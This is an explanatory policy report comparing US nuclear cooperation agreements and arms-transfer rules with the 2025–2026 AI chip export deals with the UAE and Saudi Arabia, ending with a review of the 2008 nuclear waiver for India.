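# Nuclear cooperation agreements and arms transfers as precedents for AI compute deals

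## How the United States attaches conditions to reactors, weapons and AI chips

The United States attaches conditions when it sells nuclear reactors, weapons and advanced AI chips to other countries. A buyer may have to promise not to make bomb material from reactor fuel, not to pass a missile to a neighbour, or to keep Chinese companies out of a data centre. The conditions on nuclear and arms exports go back decades, while those on AI chips are recent and have mattered most in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announced plans in 2024 and 2025 for some of the largest AI data centres in the world. In such a compute deal, a government allows companies to install large numbers of advanced AI chips in another country on stated conditions.

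Nuclear cooperation agreements and arms transfers are the natural precedents for AI chip deals. In both, the United States let a dangerous technology leave the country and tried to keep some control over it afterwards. How useful they are as precedents depends a good deal on the law, because each kind of export has its own statute, deciding department and paperwork.

| | Reactors and fuel | Weapons sold by the US government | Weapons sold by US companies | AI chips |
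|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) | Export Control Reform Act (2018) |
| Who decides | State negotiates and the President approves an agreement; the nuclear regulator then licenses each export | State approves; the Pentagon carries out the sale | State licenses the company | Commerce licenses the exporter |
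| What the buyer signs | An agreement between governments | A Letter of Offer and Acceptance with the US government | A contract with the company | A contract with the supplier, plus any assurances the licence calls for |
| What arrives | A reactor, its parts, and fuel over many years | Weapons, training, support | Weapons, technical data, services | Chips in servers, which an American firm may go on operating |

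### Reactors and fuel

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The atoms that split readily are uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, so most reactors need fuel that has been enriched to raise that share. Enrichment is usually done with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Low enrichment produces reactor fuel, while high enrichment produces bomb material. Plutonium provides a second route to a bomb. Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium as the fuel burns, and reprocessing separates that plutonium from the spent fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* describes enrichment and reprocessing plants as the most proliferation-sensitive of all nuclear facilities. A country with a reactor but neither kind of plant is still some way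 from a weapon.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, prohibits significant nuclear cooperation with another nation until the two governments have an agreement, known as a "123 agreement", on terms the statute lays down. The Secretary of State negotiates it with the technical help and concurrence of the Secretary of Energy. The President must then find in writing that it will promote the common defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk, and Congress has a period in which to object. The buyer's government guarantees, among other things, that it will not use the goods for any explosive or other military purpose. The guarantees cover the plutonium that forms in the fuel as well as the goods the supplier shipped.

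Kerr and Nikitin (2026) count more than 20 such bilateral agreements in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress. They stress that an agreement is only a framework and doesn't guarantee any sale. Each export of nuclear material or equipment still needs its own licence or other authorisation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and fuel. Some trade needs no 123 agreement. The Secretary of Energy can authorise a company to pass on reactor designs, training or fuel-fabrication know-how, and the Commerce Department, which also licenses AI chips, controls nuclear-related goods that have ordinary industrial uses.

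The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections under a system called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Safeguards can apply to a single imported item or, if they are "comprehensive", to a whole country. American law requires comprehensive safeguards for any buyer that is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). The model text that Kerr and Nikitin quote covers nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities within the territory of the State". A government that wants one American reactor therefore has to accept inspection of its whole civil programme, including what it bought from Russia or built itself, whereas no seller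 of fighter aircraft requires anything comparable.

Accounting of this kind works best on what a state has declared, because a hidden centrifuge hall would not appear in the records. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement between a state and the IAEA, gives inspectors a better chance of finding undeclared work by widening their access to information and to places beyond the declared material. The Atomic Energy Act does not make the Protocol a condition of a 123 agreement. Congress came closer in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, but that act only requires a report and a delay. If a government is not implementing a Protocol, the President must report to Congress how the agreement would serve national security, then wait 90 days before submitting the proliferation assessment that has to accompany a 123 agreement. Countries that already had an agreement in force in June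 2019 are exempt.

### Weapons

The Arms Export Control Act sets similar conditions. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the government may sell a weapon to a country only if the President finds that the sale will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The buyer must agree not to transfer the weapon to anyone else, or use it for purposes other than those for which it was supplied, without the President's consent. It must also protect the weapon about as well as the United States would. These promises cover the supplied weapon but not the rest of the buyer's armed forces.

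The United States sells weapons abroad through two channels. In one, the Foreign Military Sale, the US government is the seller. A foreign government sends a letter of request, the State Department decides whether the sale suits American policy, and the Pentagon buys the equipment or takes it from stock. The buyer signs a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which lists the goods and the terms. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon body that runs the programme, treats this letter as the legal instrument of the sale. Sales under the programme were worth $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025). Ownership generally passes to the buyer when the goods leave their point of origin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2020). Because the United States no longer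 owns the goods after that, the conditions depend on the buyer's signed agreement and on later checks by American officials.

In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells to the foreign customer under a licence from the State Department. The goods that need such a licence are on the US Munitions List. Under the U.S. Code, officials must consider, among other things, whether an export would feed an arms race or make a conflict more likely. They can approve an application, refuse it, send it back for correction, or approve it with conditions that the company must carry out, and they can later suspend or revoke the licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) reports $226.8 billion of commercial authorisations in fiscal year 2025. This figure and the one for government sales come from different years, and a licence sets a ceiling that a company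 may never reach, so the figures don't show that the commercial channel is twice the size of the government one.

### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, as modern AI models require. For the most advanced models, companies connect thousands of chips into a cluster, which needs fast links between the chips and a great deal of electricity and cooling. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, was to hold around 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study of the Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

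Clusters are mainly used for training and inference. In training, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A customer in one country can do either by renting chips in another over a network, which is called remote access.

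The Export Control Reform Act, which governs the export of AI chips, takes nearly the opposite approach to the nuclear and arms statutes. Those statutes forbid sales until the government has satisfied certain requirements. Under the Act's policy statement, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the United States is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on its economy, and only to the extent necessary. The Act also ties national security to American leadership in technology and to the ability of American firms to compete abroad. Officials can therefore cite the Act's aims as readily to allow a large chip export as to refuse one.

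The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips through its Export Administration Regulations. The regulations list controlled goods by number (advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them fall mainly under 3A090 and 4A090) and sort countries into groups. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter needs a licence to ship Nvidia's H200 chip to three groups of countries, with exceptions for some close partners, and to any firm headquartered in Macau or in the group that includes China, wherever that firm operates.

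Much of this can change quickly because it rests on regulation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that exporters were then unsure whether the older controls still applied. BIS told them in May 2026 that they did. The Diffusion Rule itself was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Under a 123 agreement, by contrast, the buyer's guarantee of safeguards holds for as long as the buyer controls the material, even if the agreement ends.

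The larger gap is that the Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent of Section 123, so Commerce can license a shipment of chips to a country whose government has promised nothing in writing. Licence conditions or a contract may still contain promises. When Microsoft invested in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in 2024, the two firms signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Both governments were involved, but Chavez describes it as an agreement between companies. He found no comparable public agreement, as of October 2025, for the clusters that Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, planned to build with Nvidia chips.

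"Delivery" is also less clearly defined for chips than for aircraft. In the Microsoft arrangement, G42 owns the data centre and Microsoft runs the cloud system inside it. In the plan with Nvidia, Humain would operate the machines itself. Both count as chip exports to the Gulf, but a condition on use is much easier to enforce when an American company runs the system.

### Three kinds of dual use

In export law, an item is dual-use if it has civilian uses and also uses in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The definition is broad enough to include a lorry. Items vary greatly in how hard it is to tell their civilian uses from the others, and the definition barely reflects this.

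With a centrifuge, the civilian and military uses lie along one line. The same machines that make reactor fuel can make bomb material if the operator runs the uranium through more stages, and an inspector who takes a sample can measure how far along the line it is. (Export lawyers would not file a centrifuge under dual-use goods. The nuclear rules cover it directly, and the "dual-use" label goes to things like the precision machine tools that could make one.)

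A fighter aircraft has almost no civilian use, and the United States classifies it as a weapon on the Munitions List. The supplier worries about who flies it and against whom. Governments may dispute whether a strike was lawful or which aircraft carried it out, but the strike itself is usually hard to hide.

The way a chip is used leaves no sample to measure and no event to observe. The same cluster can train a model that reads hospital scans and then one that picks targets for drones, with no visible change in the hardware. Only the software and data differ, and those are in the hands of whoever operates the cluster or rents time on it. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a change in the end use or end user of a controlled item within the same country is an "in-country transfer", and the Commerce Department can require permission for it, but someone still has to notice that the use has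 changed.

### Obligation, check, remedy

None of the three statutes contains a general test of a good condition, so this comparison uses its own. A safeguard carries over from reactors or weapons to chips if the buyer owes something definite (the obligation), the supplier can see whether the buyer is complying (the check), and the supplier can act if the buyer is not (the remedy). A promise without a check may still influence a buyer who cares about its reputation, but calling it a safeguard would overstate its strength.

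The conditions are among the clearest when an American company sells a power reactor to a country without nuclear weapons. The buying country must not use the supplied items for explosive or military purposes, must accept comprehensive safeguards, and must get American approval before enriching or reprocessing the supplied material. IAEA inspectors check compliance by counting the fuel assemblies and using seals and cameras to watch them between visits. Relying on an international agency instead of its own officials means the United States gives up some control, but it makes the findings harder for the buyer to dismiss as American pressure.

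A check must also come early enough to be useful, and American law recognises this in its rules on reprocessing at newer plants. Before consenting to reprocessing, the Secretaries of State and Energy must give foremost weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the other country could turn the material into a bomb.

The remedy is the weakest of the three. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States has the right to demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium produced from it. Recovering the material would be difficult, because spent fuel is heavy and intensely radioactive and a government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to cooperate. Stopping future exports is more practical, and the Atomic Energy Act requires it after a material violation of safeguards. But Kerr and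 Nikitin note that the President can waive the cut-off if he judges that it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger security, and that the waiver stands unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it.

So a reactor under safeguards passes, with some doubt about the last part. Much of the reason is physical. The reactor stays where it was built, its fuel comes in large numbered assemblies, and turning that fuel into a weapon requires another plant, which inspectors can also look for.

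## The agreement that must come before nuclear exports, and what AI deals have instead

The physical advantages of a reactor would matter less if the buyer's government had promised nothing before the fuel arrived. Section 123 requires an agreement before the fuel is exported and lists nine terms the agreement must contain.

### The nine terms

Put more plainly than in the U.S. Code, the government of a country without nuclear weapons must:

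1. Keep safeguards on everything the United States supplies, and on any plutonium made with it, for as long as it controls them, even if the agreement ends.
2. Keep IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work, as a condition of further American supply.
3. Use nothing supplied for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose.
4. Return the goods and the material produced with them, if the United States asks, after it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
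5. Get American consent before passing anything on.
6. Give the nuclear material adequate physical protection.
7. Get American approval before enriching or reprocessing the material, or otherwise altering plutonium, highly enriched uranium or spent fuel.
8. Store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places that the United States has approved in advance.
9. Accept all these terms for any plant or material that it produces with sensitive American technology, such as the know-how for an enrichment plant.

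The right of return and the inspection of a whole civil programme do not apply to recognised nuclear-weapon states. The list does not require any country to give up enrichment, though the UAE did so in its own agreement.

Several of these terms cover more than the goods the United States exports. If a country burns Russian fuel in an American reactor, it needs American approval to reprocess that fuel. If it uses American plans to build its own enrichment plant, that plant comes under the same terms as an imported one.

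All nine terms bind the buyer's government, even if a utility owns the reactor, sells it or goes bankrupt. Only the safeguards on supplied material are expressly guaranteed to outlast the agreement. The statute makes inspection of the whole civil programme a condition of continued American supply, so the United States has less leverage over a country that no longer buys from it. The statute sets no end date for the other terms, and how long they last depends largely on what the negotiators write.

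The President can exempt a proposed agreement from any of the nine requirements. He must first find that applying the requirement would harm non-proliferation or security, the same finding that lets him waive a cut-off of supplies. Congress must then vote to approve the agreement, whereas an ordinary one takes effect unless Congress blocks it. Kerr and Nikitin found that none of the agreements in force had used this exemption. India's exception came from a separate act of Congress.

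Before the President approves the text, the Secretary of State must give him a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. It compares the agreement with each of the nine terms and assesses whether the safeguards and promises are good enough to keep American help out of a weapons programme. The statement is unclassified, with a classified annex that the State Department prepares with the intelligence services. Congress's main review period cannot start without the statement. Outsiders can use it too. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, has examined the text of the US–Saudi nuclear agreement alongside the unclassified assessment.

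### The Gulf chip deals of 2025

The chip deals began with announcements. On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large reactors. G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

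The two governments also announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), a statement of four short paragraphs from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions a first data centre of 1 gigawatt, easier Emirati investment in the United States, a working group to be set up within 30 days, and "robust US security standards", which it doesn't identify. The Commerce release adds that the UAE will take measures against diversion, that both governments will tighten checks on who rents the chips, and that the computing power is reserved for American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and for other approved providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees", but the release does not reproduce them.

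Neither document gives a number of chips. The familiar figure of 500,000 a year comes from press reports, which said a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* calls this arrangement a preliminary agreement. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the announcements, lists what nobody outside the talks knew: what say the United States would have over the use of the chips, what compliance information it would receive, who could use the data centres remotely, and what penalties would follow a violation. A 123 agreement must settle such questions before the first export.

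The export licences set more definite conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). That was about a third of G42's reported annual share. The department attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

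The Saudi arrangements are less clear. Early accounts described about 1 gigawatt of computing power and a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips, within a wider $600 billion economic package. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the AI part as a set of agreements between companies. The Saudi government also seems to have made a promise. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, saw a draft American regulation which mentioned that Saudi Arabia had already had to give government-to-government assurances to get advanced chips. Their report does not describe the assurances.

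### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS replaced much of the licensing for the UAE with a regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register). BIS removed the country from two groups watched for chemical, biological and missile proliferation and added it to Country Group A:5, which contains America's closest export-control partners. It cited Emirati support against Iran, military ties and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

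The change covers far more than chips. Approved recipients can import some military items, satellites and industrial goods for civil nuclear power without individual licences. For advanced chips, BIS approved three sets of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, which get licence-free access to chips but not to the wider range of goods.
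- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The UAE had just left the country group whose buyers need a licence for the most powerful chips, so BIS announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement there and added the UAE by name to the separate rule for less powerful chips. A private company in Dubai may therefore need a licence for chips that a similar company in another A:5 country can import freely. An exporter can skip the licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

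A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. The rule took effect on 10 July, four days before its publication, with no public comment period. BIS classed it as "not significant" and estimated that fewer licence applications would save $950.

Just Security argues that the security conditions on G42's earlier shipments, including limits on remote use from China, do not apply to new ones, because they were attached to licences that G42 no longer needs. It found no new Emirati security commitments in return. Some limits remain, because approval does not override BIS's separate licence requirements for particular dangerous uses and users. But these are general prohibitions, which give American officials less to inspect than a licence that requires a named company to report.

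BIS has approved G42 and Core42 only for a trial period. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two will have to apply again to keep their status if they fail to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding text doesn't mention nationality, and provides that their authorisation expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So BIS could renew G42's approval even if the company stayed Emirati, and would still need to act if G42 moved its headquarters to Delaware.

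Nobody seems sure what becoming a U.S. company would involve. Export-control specialists told the business news service EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that they had never seen such language. It might mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake, or creating a separate American-controlled board for sensitive work. G42 had reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but would not comment on its plans. Some specialists read the deadline as a way out if chips or access leak to China, others as leverage over Emirati investment or a step towards an American government stake. The binding text fits the first two readings best, because it lets BIS decide without committing the agency to any test.

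American ownership would give US authorities more power over G42 itself but impose no duty on the Emirati government. G42 could also lose customers. It sells "sovereign AI", computing that foreign governments can treat as under their own control, but American law enforcement with a warrant can obtain data that American companies hold abroad.

| Instrument | Source of the duty | Who is bound | Duration | Who can undo it |
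|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 agreement | Statute, and an agreement between governments | The buyer's government | Set in each agreement; safeguards on supplied material last while the buyer controls it | Either government can end the cooperation, but not those safeguards |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Joint statement | Both governments, in general terms | None stated | Either government |
| Chip licences, November 2025 | Export licences with conditions | The exporter, and the buyer through the conditions | The life of the licence | Commerce |
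| UAE rule, July 2026 | Commerce regulation | Exporters and approved recipients | Open-ended; to 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | Commerce, by a new rule |
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | Contract | The two companies | Set by the contract | The two companies |

### An AI counterpart to Section 123

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to the nuclear model than anything in this table, because it rewarded governments for signing a formal agreement with the United States. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Tom's Hardware, 18 close allies faced light restrictions and the lowest tier faced a ban. In the middle tier, which included the Gulf states, companies without special approval could together import advanced chips equivalent to up to 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country. The cap would rise to 100,000 if the government signed such an agreement.

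A government could get more chips by other routes than by signing an agreement. An approved local operator that met strict security requirements could import up to 320,000 chips. Trusted American companies could each place up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one such country. For the largest of these companies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that share at more than 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. Hosting one big American cloud company could therefore bring in over six times as many chips as signing would add. Under Section 123, by contrast, a country can't import an American reactor unless it signs an agreement.

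The Trump administration dropped the rule days before companies had to comply, so nobody could learn whether the higher cap would have persuaded governments to sign. Critics already doubted that the tiers would produce cooperation. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that telling countries they may not compete breeds resentment, even where they had little chance of succeeding.

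The government also approves individual data centres through its Data Center Validated End-User programme. An operator volunteers for vetting and accepts rigorous compliance measures, and exporters can then send it advanced chips under a standing approval. Chavez counts the programme among the policies that shaped the Gulf partnerships. It gives American officials a responsible company to deal with, but the approval follows the operator, and a data centre can change owners.

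The draft that Reuters saw in March 2026 brought back government promises, requiring government-to-government assurances for foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips. Larger installations, of up to 200,000 chips, could also have required visits by American export-control officials. Above that, the United States was considering demanding security guarantees or investment in American data centres. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reports that the top threshold applied to GB300 chips owned by one company in one country. The Commerce Department confirmed only that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Gulf. BIS was still describing the older enforcement policy in July, so the draft had not taken effect by then.

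No detailed bill for an AI version of Section 123 appears to exist. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that House members introduced in May 2025. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), it would require location checks on advanced chips and make chipmakers report diversion. The bill would place these duties on American industry and would not require a foreign government to sign anything.

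Think tanks have mostly proposed better deals within existing law. Egan recommends partnerships between governments, tailored to each country, in which partners meet security standards in exchange for chips. The most advanced training would stay in the United States and its closest allies. For those allies she points to Pine Gap, a secret facility that the United States and Australia established by treaty in 1966. The Newlines Institute (2026) suggests a tiered system of chip security with the UAE, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) wants baseline security requirements in export packages that give foreign countries direct access to a lot of computing power.

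More ambitious proposals borrow from the treaties around nuclear trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among many states, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and paired with an international AI agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a full draft text. The draft is meant to stop certain AI development everywhere until it can be done safely, so it offers little guidance on what a supplier should ask of a customer.

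The July 2026 rule is probably the best argument for a statute. Eight months after attaching security conditions to G42's chips, the Commerce Department exempted the company from the licences that contained them. If the UAE government had made those promises in an agreement like a 123 agreement, they could have outlasted the licences. A published assessment would also have required officials to state how well the UAE could keep Chinese users off the chips. BIS's explanation of the rule discusses Iran but not China. A statute might also benefit buyers, because the favourable treatment is likely to be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington, according to Just Security.

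However, chips change faster than statutes do. The Diffusion Rule was written in terms of H100s, and the draft fourteen months later was written in terms of GB300s. Heavy restrictions can also strain alliances. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, thought the 2026 draft could help prevent diversion but objected that it applied globally, which suggested to him that the administration wanted leverage over allies. Egan warns that heavy restrictions encourage partners to look for computing power elsewhere.

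Neither objection seems decisive. Congress could require the recipient government to sign an agreement for exports above some threshold, and let the Commerce Department update that threshold. It could require less of close allies, much as the Atomic Energy Act requires less of nuclear-weapon states. The harder problem is deciding what the recipient government should agree to. The nuclear list works because its drafters could name the materials and processes that lead to a bomb, and nobody has yet produced a list for AI chips that is as widely accepted.

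## The exception made for India in 2008

Even nuclear exporters have made an exception for a favoured partner. In 2008 the main exporters waived for India their rule that a buyer outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection of its whole nuclear programme. The rule stayed in place for other buyers.

India needed an exception to buy American reactors. It has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments agree on common guidelines for nuclear sales, and a few years later it stopped its own nuclear exports to India. India tested again in 1998.

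*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2012), a report for Congress, describes the legal obstacles to American nuclear exports to India. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967, so American law treats India as a country without nuclear weapons. India would therefore have had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, which its weapons programme ruled out. Its 1998 tests had also triggered a ban on nuclear exports to any such country that explodes a device after March 1978. And because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required comprehensive safeguards since 1992, the United States also needed the group's other members to agree.

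### From a joint statement to a waiver

In a joint statement with India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, on 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to adjust the international rules. In March 2006 the two governments agreed on a separation plan, under which India would list its civil nuclear plants and open them to IAEA inspectors but keep its military plants off limits.

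The President already had a general power to exempt an agreement from the nine terms, but the administration wanted a law written for India. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President waive the requirement for comprehensive safeguards, Congress's review of export licences, and the penalties for the 1998 tests and for India's continuing weapons work. A future test would still end American exports. The Act also barred sales of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology, except for a few special projects.

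Before using the waiver, the President had to certify that:

- India had produced a credible separation plan.
- The IAEA's board had approved a safeguards agreement for the listed plants.
- India had made substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol.
- India was working for a treaty to ban the production of bomb material.
- India supported efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.
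- India had adopted the export controls of the Suppliers Group and of a similar group for missiles.
- The Suppliers Group had agreed by consensus to make an exception.

The two governments finished the text of their 123 agreement in July 2007, but Indian politics delayed it for a year. Singh's coalition depended on left-wing parties that opposed the deal as a strategic alliance with Washington. When he took the safeguards agreement to the IAEA anyway, they withdrew their support, and his government narrowly survived a confidence vote. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August 2008.

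The Suppliers Group was harder to persuade, because any of its 45 members could block a consensus. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland proposed changes to the American draft, and a New Zealand minister said there were about 50 amendments in total. Several governments wanted the text to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and to end all trade if India tested another weapon, but they got neither. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on the six countries.

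The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver on 6 September. Its *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear goods "for use in IAEA-safeguarded civil nuclear facilities". The waiver is based on commitments India made, including a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. Several governments said a statement by India's foreign minister on 5 September had persuaded them, but Kerr found no new commitment in it. If a member thinks India has broken a commitment, the members consult, and they can cut off supplies only by consensus. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", but it could not end the exemption alone.

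Bush submitted the agreement to Congress on 10 September, and the House approved it 17 days later by 298 votes to 117. The Senate followed on 1 October, by 86 to 13. To vote this quickly, Congress waived its own review period in the law that approved the agreement. The agreement took effect on 6 December 2008 and runs for 40 years (Kerr and Nikitin).

### What India gave and what it kept

| | What India gave | What India kept |
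|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Inspection of 14 out of 22, six of which already had it | Eight reactors, and the right to decide whether new ones are civil |
| Other plants | Inspection of some fuel-making plants | Its enrichment plants, nearly all its reprocessing plants and its fast breeder reactors |
| Nuclear tests | A continued voluntary moratorium | The freedom to test, at the risk of losing American supplies |
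| Additional Protocol | Reports to the IAEA on its nuclear exports | Freedom from most of the wider access in the standard version |
| Export controls | A promise to follow the Suppliers Group's guidelines | A right to be consulted when the guidelines change |

India decided for itself which nuclear facilities were civil and which were military, and it defined "military" broadly. It left a plant off the civil list if the plant stood in a larger complex of strategic significance, even if the plant itself did no strategic work. Reactors left off the list could still supply the public grid, so "military" mostly meant closed to inspectors.

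The United States also consented in advance to India reprocessing fuel from American reactors, provided that India did so in a new plant under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement covered two such plants, which India had not built by 2012.

According to Kerr, India has no duty to put new plants under safeguards or even to follow its separation plan, but it has an incentive to do so because only plants under safeguards can receive foreign fuel or equipment. The design is sensible because the supplier doesn't have to argue about which plants are military and only has to refuse to supply those that aren't under safeguards.

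The incentive has a weakness, though, because imported uranium can help India's military program indirectly. If a listed reactor burns fuel from Kazakhstan, India can save its own uranium for the plants that inspectors don't visit.

After the United States cut off fuel for the Tarapur plant, India also tried to protect itself against losing supplies again. The preamble to its safeguards agreement allows "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops, but does not define them. Critics feared that India might use this phrase to withdraw reactors from inspection. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, answered that the agreement's specific rules on termination override the preamble.

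### The arguments for the deal, and what followed

The Bush administration's main argument was strategic. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni 2006) quotes officials who described "a strategic vision that transcends even today's most pressing security concerns". On this view, India was a rising democracy that the United States wanted as a partner, and decades of nuclear sanctions hindered that partnership.

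India and the United States grew closer after the nuclear deal. The United States made India a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and later eased its access to American technology, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The deal probably helped, but the two countries had other reasons to cooperate, and nobody can separate the effects.

The partnership was never exclusive, however. The waiver covered every member of the Suppliers Group, and India signed a nuclear agreement with France on 30 September 2008, before the US Senate had voted. It signed one with Russia on 5 December, the day before the American agreement took effect. In a deal a year later, Russia promised to keep supplying fuel even if that agreement ended. Congress had made it American policy to press other suppliers to stop if the United States ever did, but Russia's promise made the threat of a joint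 cutoff less convincing.

Supporters also argued that the deal would bring India into the system of nuclear rules. Singh (2008) welcomed the end of India's "isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in his *Statement* on the Suppliers Group's decision. The Arms Control Association rejected that description in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) and called the waiver a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

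Supporters and critics of the exception both had a point. Eight more reactors came under the inspection plan, and India tied its export controls to international guidelines. But India was already observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, and its weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider India's Additional Protocol a weak version of the standard one. In 2011 the Suppliers Group restored part of the rule it had waived for India by limiting sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not joined. The United States supported India's membership of the Group from 2010, but the members discussed it in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision.

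Like India, Pakistan has nuclear weapons and no comprehensive safeguards. It raised strong reservations at the IAEA before the vote but got no similar waiver. China joined the consensus on India and kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the Group covered them. China had supplied Pakistan before 2008, but the waiver made this trade harder for Washington to criticise.

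The commercial argument for the exception fared worst. In September 2008 India's foreign secretary wrote that his government intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactor capacity. In September 2026 the American company Westinghouse was still "in discussions" about six reactors at Kovvada, on India's east coast, according to Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047*. India had acquired land there to house displaced residents.

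Much of the delay came from a liability law that India passed in 2010, after it received the waiver. Usually only a plant's operator is liable for an accident, up to a fixed limit, but India's law also let the operator recover money from a supplier whose equipment was defective. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the risk to suppliers as open-ended. In 2015 the two governments tried to cover it with an insurance pool, but companies still found the insurance expensive and the remaining risk too high, according to *Back in Play*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

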